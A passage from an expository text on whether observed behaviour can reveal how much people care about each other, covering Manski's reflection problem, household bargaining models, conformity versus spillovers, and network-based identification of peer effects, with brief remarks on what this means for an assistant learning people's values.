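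Simon and colleagues show that, under much more general formulas, the second kind of care can usually be rewritten as the first. This helps an assistant serving only two people. It can use λ = a to predict their choices, and it can add up their own rewards without knowing which kind of care they have.

With three or more people, care can pass from one person to another. Suppose Ana's mother gives Ana's total utility a weight of 0.5, Ana gives her friend's a weight of 0.4, and nobody else cares about anyone. The mother's utility is then her own reward, plus 0.5 times Ana's, plus 0.2 times the friend's. She would give up something for the friend, even if they had never met, because Ana would be glad. An experimenter who varied all three payoffs could measure the 0.5 and the 0.2, but a mother who put those weights directly on Ana's and the friend's rewards would make the same choices. If Ana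 stopped caring about her friend, only the mother who cared about the friend through Ana would stop too.

Group size also begins to matter. If everyone gives each other person's total utility a weight of 0.2, their choices in a pair imply a λ of 0.2. In a group of three, the same people act as if they gave each other person's own reward a weight of 0.25, and in a group of five, 0.5, because each person's reward now pleases several people who care about one another. An observer who assumed that people cared about others' own rewards, and not their total utility, would think that they had become kinder as the group grew.

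If people care too much about each other, the calculation breaks down. In a group of six with the same weights of 0.2, each person's weights on the others add up to 1, and the feedback from sharing each other's pleasure never settles. Keeping that total below 1 for everyone is enough to prevent this. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, worked out more generally when such systems give each person a definite ranking of outcomes, and which different systems produce the same rankings.

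## Why can watching one group leave the answer open?

Experimenters decide who plays with whom and what each choice is worth, but in ordinary life people choose much of their own company and constantly react to one another. An observer who wants to know whether a parent watches horror out of love for their son must first find out whether the son affects what the parent watches. They might both watch horror because they share a taste for it, or because their streaming service offers little else.

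Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, asked whether an observer who sees how a whole population behaves can tell if a group's average behaviour influences its members. Economists call this the reflection problem. The observer can't tell without knowing who belongs to which group, and often can't even then.

The name comes from a comparison with a mirror. Suppose you see a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. Manski, in *Identification problems in the social sciences and everyday life*, lists three explanations: the image makes the person move, the person makes the image move, or both respond to something else. No number of such observations could show which is right. We reject the first explanation because we know something about optics and people. A group's average behaviour is like the image because it consists of what the members do.

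### Why members of a group act alike

Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, distinguishes three reasons why people in the same group tend to behave similarly:

- Endogenous effects: people respond to how the others behave. A student works harder because classmates get high marks.
- Contextual effects: people respond to what the others are like. A student does better because classmates come from educated families, whatever marks those classmates get.
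- Correlated effects: people don't influence each other, but they have similar traits or face similar conditions. Classmates do well because they share a good teacher.

Endogenous and contextual effects are both peer effects. Correlated effects are not, although they can look the same from outside.

Real patterns are often consistent with all three kinds of effect. Blume, Durlauf and colleagues (2010), in *Identification of Social Interactions*, consider why students from poor neighbourhoods are less likely to finish high school. Their parents may have less to spend on education or may pass on fewer of the skills that schools reward, and the local schools may be worse. These are all correlated effects. The adults nearby may make education look unrewarding, which is a contextual effect, or students may copy friends who drop out, which is an endogenous effect.

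Researchers have sometimes had one effect in mind but measured another. Manski (1991) gives the example of Crane's "epidemic" theory, in which teenagers drop out of school because others nearby do. But Crane's statistical model related dropping out to the occupations of people in the neighbourhood, which is a contextual effect.

### The derivation

Suppose a student's score, yᵢ, depends on the average score in the class, ȳ, on the student's own preparation before the course, zᵢ, and on the average preparation in the class, z̄:

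yᵢ = β·ȳ + η·zᵢ + δ·z̄.

Here β is the endogenous effect, δ is the contextual effect, and η is the effect of a student's own preparation. We leave out correlated effects and random variation for now, and assume the class is large enough that no single student moves the average.

Averaging both sides over the class gives ȳ = β·ȳ + (η + δ)·z̄. If β is not 1, then

ȳ = (η + δ)·z̄ / (1 − β).

The average score is therefore a fixed multiple of average preparation. No class ever has a high value of one without a correspondingly high value of the other, so an observer can't see which of them students respond to. Putting this expression for ȳ back into the first equation gives

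yᵢ = η·zᵢ + [(βη + δ) / (1 − β)]·z̄.

We can work out η and the number in square brackets from scores and preparation in many classes. But that number gives only one equation for two unknowns, β and δ, just as the worker's effort with Ana gave only one equation for a and λ.

Suppose η and the number in brackets are both 1. A student's score is then their own preparation plus the class's average preparation. If that average is 4 in class A and 6 in class B, a student with preparation 5 scores 9 in class A and 11 in class B. At least three explanations fit these scores. The last column of the table shows what each predicts if half a class gets exam coaching that adds one point directly to their scores, without changing anyone's preparation.

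| Endogenous effect (β) | Contextual effect (δ) | Score in class A | Score in class B | Gain for uncoached students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 9 | 11 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 9 | 11 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 11 | 0 |

When β is 0.5, the coaching first raises the class average by half a point. Everyone responds to the higher average, which raises it by another quarter of a point, then an eighth, and so on until the total rise is one point. Uncoached students gain half a point. When β is zero, there is no feedback, so they gain nothing. Manski calls this feedback a social multiplier, and a school deciding whether to pay for coaching would need to know its size.

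A head teacher who only wanted to move one student from class A to class B would not need to know β, because all three explanations predict a gain of 2.

### What the observer can still learn

If there are no correlated effects and the number in brackets is not zero, β and δ can't both be zero, so some peer effect exists. But a value of zero doesn't rule out peer effects. With β = 0.5 and δ = −0.5, for example, students copy successful classmates but suffer from being in a well-prepared class, and the two effects cancel.

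With correlated effects, even this modest conclusion no longer follows. Suppose nobody influences anybody, but the teacher in class A adds 4 points to every score and the better teacher in class B adds 6. The scores would be exactly those in the table. Moffitt (2001), in *Policy Interventions, Low-level Equilibria and Social Interactions*, shows that poor measurement can have a similar result. A family's income in one year is a rough guide to its usual income, and neighbours tend to have similar usual incomes. The neighbours' average can therefore help predict how a child does at school simply because it reveals more about the child's own family than one year's income does.

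An observer who watches only one class learns even less. In class A, every student scores their own preparation plus 4. Those 4 points could come from classmates or the teacher, or be points that any student would get in any class. Average preparation never changes within one class, so the observer can't even work out the number in brackets.

With pairs such as the parent and son, the observer can't be sure even of η, the effect of a person's own taste, whereas in the large class the observer at least learned how much students' own preparation mattered. In Moffitt's two-person version, each person responds to the other's behaviour and traits. Suppose the hours of horror each person watches equal their own taste for it plus half the other's taste, both measured on some scale. Perhaps each responds fully to their own taste and half as much to the other's taste (η = 1, β = 0, δ = 0.5). Or perhaps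 each responds less to their own taste and copies half of what the other watches (η = 0.75, β = 0.5, δ = 0).

Many researchers get an answer by assuming one of the two effects is absent. If the observer of the parent and son assumes that δ is zero, they will estimate β as 0.5, even if the first explanation is true and β is really zero. The assumption is safer for some traits than for others. Blume and colleagues show that an observer can make progress with a trait that affects the person who has it but doesn't directly affect the rest of the group. For example, bad eyesight might lower a student's own score and affect classmates only through that score.

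Even when δ is zero, the groups have to differ in the right way. If a school puts students of identical preparation together, each student's preparation equals the class average, and the observer can't separate their effects. If every class has the same average preparation, the observer has no differences between classes to learn from. Manski's 1991 paper concludes that the traits that define groups and the traits that affect behaviour must be moderately related.

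Other assumptions can also separate β from δ in theory. For example, people might respond to last year's average rather than this year's, to the median, or along a particular curve. But the observer has to know the right delay, statistic or curve beforehand, and behaviour in the group will rarely reveal it. Changes in group membership can reveal more, as later sections explain. Even a precise estimate of β, however, would measure influence rather than care.

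### When the observer doesn't know who is in the group

So far the observer has known that students respond to their own class. But students might instead compare themselves with friends, others of the same ethnicity or an older sister. The first result in Manski's 1991 paper is that behaviour alone can't reveal which group matters, or whether any group does.

In Manski's example, an observer knows each student's ability, ethnicity and achievement, but the observer's conclusion depends on a guess about which students influence each other. Suppose the observer guesses that students are influenced by others of the same ability and ethnicity. Everyone in such a group has the same ability, so on average students achieve exactly what their group achieves. The data then fit the view that students follow their group and that ability has no effect of its own. Now suppose the observer guesses that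 the group is everyone of the same ethnicity, and that ability and ethnicity can also affect achievement directly. The same averages then fit the view that groups have no influence, as long as the formula for the direct effects is flexible enough to match them.

This mistake is easy to miss with a common statistical method, which fits a straight line to predict each person's behaviour from their group's average. If the average includes the person, the slope is one however the groups are formed, provided their averages differ. Even sorting students by the last digit of their phone number would give that slope. In *The Perils of Peer Effects*, Angrist calls such results vacuous when the analysis includes nothing else about the people. Leaving each person out of their own group's average helps little, because the slope then depends on how alike the members are, for whatever reason.

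Manski's theorem is about average behaviour, not altruism weights, but a value learner faces a similar difficulty when it doesn't know whom a person has in mind. Suppose the worker from the earlier example puts an effort of 2 into practice tasks that benefit nobody else and 2.5 into a job with Ana. If the extra half unit is for Ana, whose stake is 1, the worker has λ = 0.5 towards her. But the job may also be for a customer whose stake is 5, in which case the worker could be indifferent to Ana and have a weight of 0.1 on the customer's reward. If Ben, whose stake is 3, took Ana's place on the same customer's job, the worker would put in 3.5 under the first explanation and 2.5 under the second. A learner that didn't know about the customer would consider only the first explanation.

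The obvious remedy is to ask people. Manski argues in the 1992 paper that researchers need people's own statements to identify their reference groups, and cites a study by Woittiez and Kapteyn that asked people about their "social environments". Manski also points out that researchers rarely check whether people know how their supposed group behaves. An assistant can easily ask its user whom a choice is for.

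### Care and bargaining power in a household

Even if the observer knows exactly who is in the group and what each member wants for themselves, the choices the members make together can fail to show whether they care about each other.

Economists once treated a household as a single person with one set of preferences. In *Rational Household Labor Supply*, Chiappori (1988) proposed treating it as two people who may want different things but reach efficient decisions. A decision is efficient if no other affordable option would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. This approach, called the collective model, makes no assumption about how the couple reach their decisions, whether by bargaining, habit or affection.

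Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010), in *The Economics of the Family*, use the model to study couples who care about each other. In the notation used here, Maria's effective reward is r_M + λ_M·r_T and her partner Tom's is r_T + λ_T·r_M. Any choice that is efficient for this couple would also be efficient for a selfish couple with the same own rewards. If it weren't, some other affordable option would raise one person's own reward without lowering the other's. That option would make Maria or Tom better off and neither worse off, so their original choice would not have been efficient.

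The selfish couple may need to have a different balance of power. If further gains matter less and less to each person, an efficient couple acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of their effective rewards. Let μ be Maria's bargaining weight, with Tom's set to 1. The sum is

μ·(r_M + λ_M·r_T) + (r_T + λ_T·r_M) = (μ + λ_T)·r_M + (1 + μλ_M)·r_T.

A selfish couple would make the same choices if Maria's bargaining weight were

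m = (μ + λ_T) / (1 + μλ_M).

Suppose Tom makes all the decisions (μ = 0) but gives Maria's reward half the weight of his own. Then m = 0.5, and the couple choose exactly as they would if both were selfish and Maria had half as much power as Tom. If they have £100 to divide, with logarithmic rewards as in the example of Alice and Bob, Maria gets £33 and Tom £67 in either case. Even an observer who had learned both people's own rewards from years of watching them live alone could not tell whether Maria gets her share because Tom cares about her or because she has bargaining power.

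Very unequal outcomes are more informative, because some choices that are efficient for selfish people are not efficient for people who care about each other. If Maria and Tom each had an altruism weight of 0.5, m would lie between 0.5 and 2 however they shared power, so neither would get less than £33. If Maria gets £90 and Tom £10, m is 9, and her altruism weight towards Tom can be at most about 0.11. An equal split rules out very little. The exact bound also depends on the logarithmic rewards and on the scale used to compare their rewards.

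The argument assumes that neither person is spiteful. A spiteful Tom might refuse an option that would help Maria without making him worse off, while a selfish couple would accept it. The argument also assumes that each person cares about the other's reward as the other judges it. If Tom wants Maria to eat vegetables that she dislikes, the couple may buy food that no efficient selfish couple would buy. An observer who knew Maria's tastes could notice this, so care that overrides her tastes can be easier to detect than care that respects them.

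The third condition is efficiency. Browning and colleagues think it plausible for everyday decisions between people who know each other well, but less so for rare ones, such as moving to another city, where neither can count on a later chance to return a favour. Social norms can also prevent efficiency. Browning and colleagues cite Udry's finding that households in Burkina Faso divided farm inputs inefficiently because custom reserved some crops for men and others for women. Efficiency may also be hard to check from spending alone. *The Engel Curves of Noncooperative Households*, by Chiappori and Naidoo, shows that in data comparing households with different incomes, any spending pattern that fits a couple who do not cooperate also fits an efficient couple.

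*Collective Labour Supply and Welfare* (Chiappori, 1989) shows that the hours two people work can reveal each one's preferences between leisure and consumption, and how the couple share their other income, apart from a fixed amount that the data cannot determine. Browning and colleagues explain that an efficient couple who care about each other can also be described as dividing their income and then each spending their own part, at least when they consume everything separately. The hours therefore help to show how the money is shared, but not whether Tom gives Maria her part out of love or because she insists on it.

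The difference would matter if the balance of power changed. Suppose Maria and Tom split their £100 equally, and Maria then gained complete control of the money. If she were selfish, she would keep all of it, but with an altruism weight of 0.5 she would still give Tom £33. The parent's film nights raise the same doubt. An evening alone could show the assistant that the parent prefers comedy, but not whether the parent puts up with horror to please the son or because the son always gets his way.

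## Does influence between people show that they care about each other?

Even if an observer has solved the reflection problem and knows exactly how much harder a worker tries when a partner tries harder, that number is not the worker's altruism weight. People respond to one another for reasons unrelated to kindness, and someone who cares a great deal about a partner may not respond to the partner's behaviour at all.

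### What economists call social utility

The vocabulary invites the mistake. Blume, Brock and colleagues (2015), in *Linear Social Interactions Models*, set out a game in which each person's utility has a private part and a social part. In their example, students at a school choose how much effort to make. The private part is what effort is worth to the student, minus what it costs. Its worth depends on the student's own ability and background, and also on classmates' families, who may volunteer or donate supplies. The social part is

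−(φ/2) × (own effort − friends' average effort)².

Blume and colleagues interpret this as a pressure to conform, and φ sets how much it matters relative to the private part. The formula doesn't include classmates' satisfaction, so a student with a large φ could still not care at all about their friends. The paper opens with an 1842 speech in which Abraham Lincoln asked what a man would charge to sit through a sermon wearing his wife's bonnet. The man would charge a lot because he would be embarrassed, not because he cares about the congregation.

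Many papers on peer effects use λ for the strength of influence, but here it always means the altruism weight.

### Three ways a partner can matter

The worker from the earlier example chooses an effort x at a cost of x²/2, and the partner chooses an effort y. The observer measures the slope, which is how much x rises when y rises by one unit.

Effort may be worth more when the partner works too, as when two people carry a sofa. Economists call this a spillover. The worker's own reward is then

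a·x − x²/2 + θ·x·y,

where θ is the strength of the spillover. The partner's own reward also contains θ·x·y, since both of them want the sofa moved. One more unit of effort brings the worker a + θy and the partner θy, and the worker counts the partner's gain at weight λ. The worker stops where these benefits equal the cost of the extra unit, x, so

x = a + θ(1 + λ)y.

Care does make the slope steeper, but the observer sees only the product θ(1 + λ).

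Now suppose there is no spillover, and the worker simply dislikes being out of step. A selfish worker's reward is a·x − x²/2 − (φ/2)(x − y)². An extra unit of effort now has a further cost of φ(x − y), so a − x − φ(x − y) = 0 at the best choice, and

x = a/(1 + φ) + [φ/(1 + φ)]·y.

The slope is φ/(1 + φ), which does not depend on altruism. If the partner also dislikes the gap and the worker cares about that, φ(1 + λ) replaces φ. The slope then depends partly on care, but we again cannot tell how much from the slope alone.

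Finally, the worker's effort may bring the partner a benefit of e·x, whatever the partner does, as with Ana and Ben, where x = a + λe. The partner's effort does not appear in this formula, so the slope is zero however large λ is. Care only adds a fixed amount, λe, to the worker's effort.

### Five explanations for one slope

Suppose the observer finds that x = 1.4 + 0.3y. When two such workers form a pair, each puts in 2. All the explanations in the table predict exactly this behaviour with any partner. The last column gives the effort from each worker that would maximise the total of their own rewards.

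| Explanation | Altruism weight (λ) | Effort alone | Best effort for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover, θ = 0.3 | 0 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Spillover, θ = 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Spillover, θ = 0.4 | −0.25 | 1.4 | 7 |
| Conformity, φ = 3/7 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Conformity, φ = 2/7 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

A slope of 0.3 is therefore consistent with indifference, care and even mild spite. The difference would matter to an assistant helping the pair plan their work. Two selfish workers with a spillover of 0.3 put in far too little effort, because each ignores what their work is worth to the other. The caring pair would gain less from working harder, and the conformists would gain nothing.

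Care can also make people do less when a partner does more. If two people share a flat, an hour of cleaning by one makes an hour by the other less useful, so θ is negative. With θ = −0.2, the slope is −0.2 for a selfish flatmate and −0.3 for one with λ = 0.5. An observer who took a more positive response as a sign of more affection would wrongly conclude that the selfish flatmate cares more.

The observer cannot learn the stakes by watching the partner when the worker's effort simply adds to or subtracts from the partner's reward. In *A Theory of Network Games Part I*, Root and Sadler (2026) point out that adding any function of other people's actions to someone's utility leaves that person's own incentives unchanged. Ben's reward may rise or fall by 3 with each unit of the worker's effort, but Ben's own effort doesn't change that effect, so he behaves the same way in either case. Root and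 Sadler give an example of two utility functions that produce identical choices, although a person with one benefits when others do more and a person with the other would prefer them to do less. They conclude that economists can use such functions interchangeably to predict behaviour but need more caution in judging welfare.

### Separating conformity from spillovers

If every student has friends, behaviour cannot separate conformity from spillovers either. Blume and colleagues show that the two versions of their game are then observationally equivalent, with a slope of φ/(1 + φ) in one and φ in the other. The "effort alone" column suggests a way to separate them, because a wish to conform, unlike a spillover, holds people back from following their own inclinations. In the conformist rows, raising a by one unit adds only 0.7 to the worker's effort beside a given partner but a full unit when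 the worker is alone. In the spillover rows, it adds a full unit in both settings.

*Toward a General Theory of Peer Effects* (Boucher, Rendall and colleagues, 2024) separates conformity from spillover by comparing students who had friends with students who had none. If traits such as age or a mother's education predict behaviour less strongly among students with friends, the difference measures conformity. The rest of the friends' influence is spillover. The data came from Add Health, a survey of American teenagers in 1994 and 1995 that asked each student to name up to five male and five female best friends. The sample had over 70,000 students in 134 schools, and 14 to 15 percent named no friends. The paper also estimates whether students respond to their friends' average behaviour or mainly to their most or least active friends.

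Spillovers had the larger effect on grades, self-esteem and exercise, while conformity had the larger effect on study effort, risky behaviour, fighting, smoking and drinking. Boucher and colleagues also group social clubs with the spillover outcomes, although their estimates of the two effects are equal for clubs.

*Quantile Peer Effect Models* (Houndetoungan, 2025) analysed about 75,000 students from the same survey. Its model controlled for the background of each student's friends and estimated separate effects for friends with low, middling and high scores. The table compares some of the results. In each study, the spillover and conformity figures add up to the total slope.

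| Activity | Spillover, 2024 study | Conformity, 2024 study | Spillover, 2025 study | Conformity, 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Exercise | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Study effort | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Drinking | −0.05 | 0.64 | −0.02 | 0.52 |
| Social clubs | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Self-esteem | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Fighting | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

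The studies agree about grades, exercise and drinking. They disagree about which effect dominates for self-esteem and fighting, so the split between the effects seems to depend a good deal on the rest of the model.

It also depends on the assumption that a given trait affects the private benefit of effort equally for students with and without friends. Boucher and colleagues concede that this can be a strong assumption. Friendless students may differ from others in other ways too, and some may not be friendless at all. *Identifying Peer Effects in Networks with Unobserved Effort and Isolated Students* (Houndetoungan, Kouame and Vlassopoulos, 2024) reports that 22 percent of students in the survey have no recorded friends, but that other students named half of these as friends.

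That paper also shows how much the estimated influence of friends can depend on how a model handles students without friends. A good teacher may add a point to everyone's grades without changing anyone's effort. For a student with friends, this also raises the friends' average grade, which a standard model wrongly counts as extra effort by the friends. A student without friends has no such average, so one adjustment per school cannot fit both groups. The estimated effect of a one-point rise in friends' grades was 0.507 points with a single adjustment per school and 0.856 with separate adjustments for students with and without friends.

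The best policy depends on whether influence works through conformity or spillovers. Boucher and colleagues calculated the taxes and subsidies that would bring each student's behaviour to the level best for everyone. If influence works through spillovers, everyone does too little, and a planner should subsidise them all. If it works through conformity, the planner should subsidise some students and tax others, since one student's effort can pull the group's norm towards or away from what suits the rest.

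None of this measures care. Knowing how a student behaves alone lets us distinguish the three spillover rows in the earlier table from the two conformity rows, but not the rows within either group. When the partner leaves, both the spillover and the person the student might care about are gone.

### Influence when nothing is at stake

Laboratory experiments can test whether people still influence each other when their choices don't affect each other's earnings. Thöni and Gächter (2014), in *Peer Effects and Social Preferences in Voluntary Cooperation*, put participants in groups of one employer and two workers. The employer paid both workers the same wage, and each worker chose an effort from 1 to 20. Effort cost the worker money and benefited the employer, but had no effect on the other worker's earnings. The workers then saw each other's choices and could revise their own. Only one worker's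 revision, picked at random, counted, and the other worker's effort stayed at its original level.

Workers tended to cut their effort when they saw that their colleague had done less, but hardly raised it when they saw that their colleague had done more. Altruism towards the colleague cannot explain this, because the colleague's stake was zero. Altruism towards the employer doesn't explain it easily either. A worker with a constant λ towards the employer would ignore the colleague, and one who helped because the employer was badly off would have less reason to help once the colleague had helped. Thöni and Gächter found that most of the main economic theories of concern for others predict either no relationship between the two efforts or a negative one, and they suggest conformity, social norms or a wish for esteem as explanations instead.

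Gächter, Nosenzo and Sefton (2012), in *Peer Effects in Pro-Social Behavior*, ran a similar experiment in which the workers chose one after the other, and also found that the first worker's effort influenced the second's. A dislike of unequal earnings explained the second worker's choices better than norms did. A worker who tries hard beside an idle colleague on the same wage ends up with less money, and can close the gap by working less. On this explanation, the second worker does care about the other's payoff, but because it affects who is ahead. An observer who interpreted the influence as an altruism weight would be wrong about how these workers would treat a colleague who needed help.

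### What would isolate the altruism weight

In the earlier example, the observer worked out λ by replacing Ana with Ben, whose stake was higher. With a spillover, this method can give the wrong answer. Suppose θ = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, and a partner who puts in 4 replaces one who puts in 2. The stake, θy, rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and the worker's effort rises from 2 to 2.6. Dividing the change in effort by the change in stake gives 1.5, which is 1 + λ rather than λ. The extra 1 appears because the harder-working partner increases the worker's own reward from effort by as much as the partner's, so even a completely selfish worker would appear to have λ = 1.

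The observer needs to change what the partner gains without changing the worker's own reward. Suppose someone pays the partner a bonus of 1 for each unit of the worker's effort, and the partner's own effort stays the same. The selfish workers in the table of five explanations would not respond. The caring worker with a spillover would put in 0.5 more, and the spiteful worker 0.25 less. The caring conformist would put in only 0.35 more, because the wish to match the partner's effort limits the response. The worker must know about the bonus and must not expect thanks or a share of it.

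The other route is to measure the spillover, θ, separately, for example by recording how much more a worker produces and earns per hour when a partner is also working. If the slope is 0.3 and θ is 0.2, then λ = 0.3/0.2 − 1 = 0.5. This estimate is sensitive to small errors in θ. If the observer took θ to be 0.15, λ would come out as 1, and if they took it to be 0.3, λ would be zero. Production records also leave out the pleasure of working alongside someone, which would belong in θ too.

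An observer who can do neither still has reason to doubt that colleagues are indifferent to one another and that the whole slope is spillover. Rotemberg (1994) argues in *Human Relations in the Workplace* that workers can benefit from feeling altruistic towards each other when their choices are strategically linked. In the spillover example, a worker who comes to care about the partner will try harder, and if the partner sees this and tries harder in response, the worker gains. Care may therefore be common in the same jobs where spillovers are strong.

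Researchers can also change the stake outside the laboratory. DellaVigna, List and colleagues hired people to stuff envelopes for charities and a grocery store (*Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work*, 2021). They varied the pay per envelope to learn how burdensome effort was, and separately varied how much each envelope would bring the employer. Doubling the employer's return raised output by only 1.6 percent, which they could not distinguish from no effect.

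## Which changes in group membership identify peer influence?

An observer has to measure one person's influence on another before working out how much of it comes from care. Observing a single group isn't enough because the others' behaviour and traits vary together, which is known as the reflection problem. Comparing groups can help, but only if they differ in a way that lets the observer separate the effects of behaviour from those of traits.

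In the exam example, a student's score depends on their own preparation, with strength η, on the others' average score, with strength β (the endogenous effect), and on the others' average preparation, with strength δ (the contextual effect).

### Groups of different sizes

A student's classmates don't include the student, so the best-prepared student in a class has weaker classmates, on average, than everyone else has. The difference is large in a group of three and negligible in a lecture hall. Lee (2007), in *Identification and estimation of econometric models with group interactions*, used this variation with group size to separate β from δ.

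Compare two students in the same group of n people, one of them a point better prepared than the other. They share all their classmates except each other, so the stronger student's classmates are less well prepared, by 1/(n − 1) of a point on average. If the stronger student scores s points more, their classmates also score s/(n − 1) less on average. Adding up the three influences gives

s = η − δ/(n − 1) − β·s/(n − 1),

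and therefore

s = [(n − 1)η − δ] / (n − 1 + β).

A good teacher who adds the same number of points to both scores does not change s, so this comparison also removes correlated effects that everyone in the group shares. The table gives s at η = 1 for the three explanations that fitted the same scores in large classes.

| Endogenous effect (β) | Contextual effect (δ) | s in a pair | s in a group of 5 | s in a group of 25 |
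|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

In the last row, students in a pair gain as much from their partner's preparation as from their own, so the two students get the same score. In groups of 25, the three explanations are almost impossible to tell apart.

Each group size gives the observer one value of s, and there are three unknowns, so the observer needs at least three sizes. For example, values of 0.67 for pairs and 0.89 for groups of five fit both β = 0.5, δ = 0, η = 1 and β = 0, δ = 0.30, η = 0.96. Groups of three would distinguish these explanations, but only narrowly, since the first predicts 0.800 and the second 0.815. Two sizes are enough if the observer knows that groups don't differ in teachers or other shared conditions, because average scores in different groups then provide information too.

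*Peer Effects in Networks* (Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin, 2019) explains why the difference that the third group size must reveal is subtle. If β is zero, s falls in a straight line as 1/(n − 1) rises. An endogenous effect bends the line, and the observer has to measure the bend. Having groups of very different sizes helps, as *Do Peers Affect Student Achievement?* (Boucher and colleagues, 2014) confirmed in simulations. That paper was the first to apply Lee's method to real data, from secondary schools in Quebec. It covered mathematics, science, French and history, and wherever the endogenous effect was statistically significant, it was positive.

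The method also assumes that β, δ and η are the same in groups of every size. This is hard to believe when the groups range from a pair to a class of 25, since a student may pay close attention to one partner and little to a crowd. In *Social Networks with Unobserved Links*, Lewbel, Qu and Tang found that peer effects tended to be larger in bigger classes in data from Project STAR, an experiment with class sizes in Tennessee schools. If influence itself changes with class size, an observer using Lee's formula will mistake part of that change for the bend.

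### Luck in small classes

Chance also affects the average ability of a small class more than that of a large one, where strong and weak pupils tend to balance out. Average scores should therefore vary more among small classes than among large ones, and the difference should be greater still if pupils influence each other. *Identifying Social Interactions Through Conditional Variance Restrictions* (Graham, 2008) uses this extra difference to measure peer influence.

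Suppose schools assign both pupils and teachers to classes at random, and let σ² be the variance of pupils' own abilities. The variance of class averages is then

variance due to teachers + γ²·σ²/n,

where γ is a social multiplier, the number of points by which the average score rises when average ability rises by enough to add one point directly. Without peer influence, γ is 1. If teachers vary equally in small and large classes, their part disappears when the observer subtracts one variance from the other. With σ² = 0.75, for example, σ²/n is 0.05 in classes of 15 and 0.03 in classes of 25. The averages of the small classes should have a variance 0.02 higher if pupils don't influence each other. If the gap is 0.07, γ² is 3.5.

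Graham applied the method to kindergarten mathematics scores in 317 Project STAR classrooms. In the supplement to the paper, one estimate of γ² is 3.45 with a standard error of 1.01, so γ is about 1.9 and probably between 1.2 and 2.3. On the same data, a more familiar test, based on whether classmates' sex, race and eligibility for free lunches predict scores, was too imprecise to rule out either no influence or a multiplier of 2. The variance method can do better because it uses all the differences between pupils, including unrecorded ones.

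But γ combines the two peer effects. With η = 1, it equals (1 + δ)/(1 − β), so a multiplier of 1.86 could mean β = 0.46 and δ = 0, or β = 0 and δ = 0.86. The estimate also depends on the assumption about teachers, and Graham calculated how badly that assumption would have to fail to explain the whole result. If the effects of teachers in regular classes have a standard deviation of 0.1, as some studies suggest, the effects of teachers in small classes would have to vary 2.6 times as much. If the standard deviation is 0.3, which Graham considers an upper bound, a ratio of 1.28 would be enough. Graham calls even that a large difference, but it is much more plausible than a ratio of 2.6.

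### Friends of friends

In a classroom where everyone influences everyone, all students have nearly the same peers. Friendship circles overlap only partly, so Dina may listen to Emil, and Emil to Farah, though Dina has no contact with Farah. Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin (2009), in *Identification of peer effects through social networks*, showed that missing links like the one between Dina and Farah usually solve the reflection problem.

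Suppose Farah gets one more point of preparation, and take η = 1. If β = 0.5 and δ = 0, Farah's score rises by 1, Emil copies half of that and gains 0.5, and Dina copies half of Emil's gain and gains 0.25. If instead β = 0 and δ = 0.5, Emil still gains 0.5, but because he responds to Farah's preparation. Dina gains nothing, because she responds only to Emil's preparation, which hasn't changed. In general, Emil gains βη + δ and Dina gains β times as much. Dividing Dina's gain by Emil's gives β, and subtracting βη from Emil's gain then gives δ.

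Farah's preparation is what economists call an instrument for Emil's score: it moves his score, and it can reach Dina in no other way.

The general condition uses a matrix, G, with one row for each person. The row shares a weight of 1 equally among the people who influence that person. Multiplying everyone's preparation by G gives the average preparation of each person's friends, and multiplying by G again (G²) gives the average for friends of friends. The identity matrix, I, simply returns each person's own preparation. In the chain, the matrices pick out these people:

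| | I | G | G² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | Dina | Emil | Farah |
| Emil | Emil | Farah | nobody |
| Farah | Farah | nobody | nobody |

The observer can recover β and δ if I, G and G² are linearly independent, meaning that no combination of two of them produces the third. The chain meets this condition because only G² connects Dina to Farah. A pair who influence each other does not, because each person is their own partner's partner, so G² = I. A group of three does not either, because a friend's friends are yourself and the remaining member, so G² = ½I + ½G. Any set of equal-sized groups fails in the same way, but groups of different sizes meet the condition, since no single formula for G² fits them all. Lee's result is therefore a special case of this one.

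If everyone in the network shares a teacher or some other unrecorded advantage, the condition is stricter, and G³ must also be independent of the other three. It is enough for two people in the network to be three links apart. An office where staff deal only with their manager, and the manager with all of them, does not qualify.

Bramoullé and colleagues used the method to study how many clubs and teams, on a scale from 0 to 4, were joined by each of 55,208 students in Add Health, a survey of American teenagers. When a student's friends joined one more club or team on average, the student joined 0.47 more. The standard error was 0.26, so even with this many students, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from just below zero to almost 1.

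### When friends of friends reveal little

Angrist also criticised this design. If people in a chain ignore each other but have similar luck to their neighbours, their behaviour still satisfies an equation in which each person copies the neighbour's behaviour with strength β and responds to the neighbour's traits with strength −βη. An observer could therefore mistake the effect of similar luck for peer influence.

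In their 2019 survey, Bramoullé and colleagues reply that their conditions already exclude this case. If δ = −βη, neither Emil nor Dina gains anything from Farah's preparation, so the ratio of their gains is undefined. This happens only if the two peer effects cancel exactly, which they can't do if β is positive and η and δ have the same sign.

Even when a network makes it possible to separate the two effects algebraically, unrecorded factors may still affect people's traits as well as their behaviour, as the economist Zacchia points out. If Dina and Farah live in the same neighbourhood and go to the same good tutor, Farah's preparation will predict Dina's score even if Emil has no influence on anyone.

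The design can also fail when people have many friends, because the estimate becomes too imprecise. Bramoullé and colleagues simulated a school of 240 students in which the true endogenous effect was 0.47. The standard error was 0.01 when students had two or three friends on average and 0.41 when they had about 24. With about 48 friends each, it was 1.1, more than twice the true effect. In a network that dense, almost every student is a friend of a friend of every other, so the average for friends of friends barely varies between students, and an observer can learn little from it.

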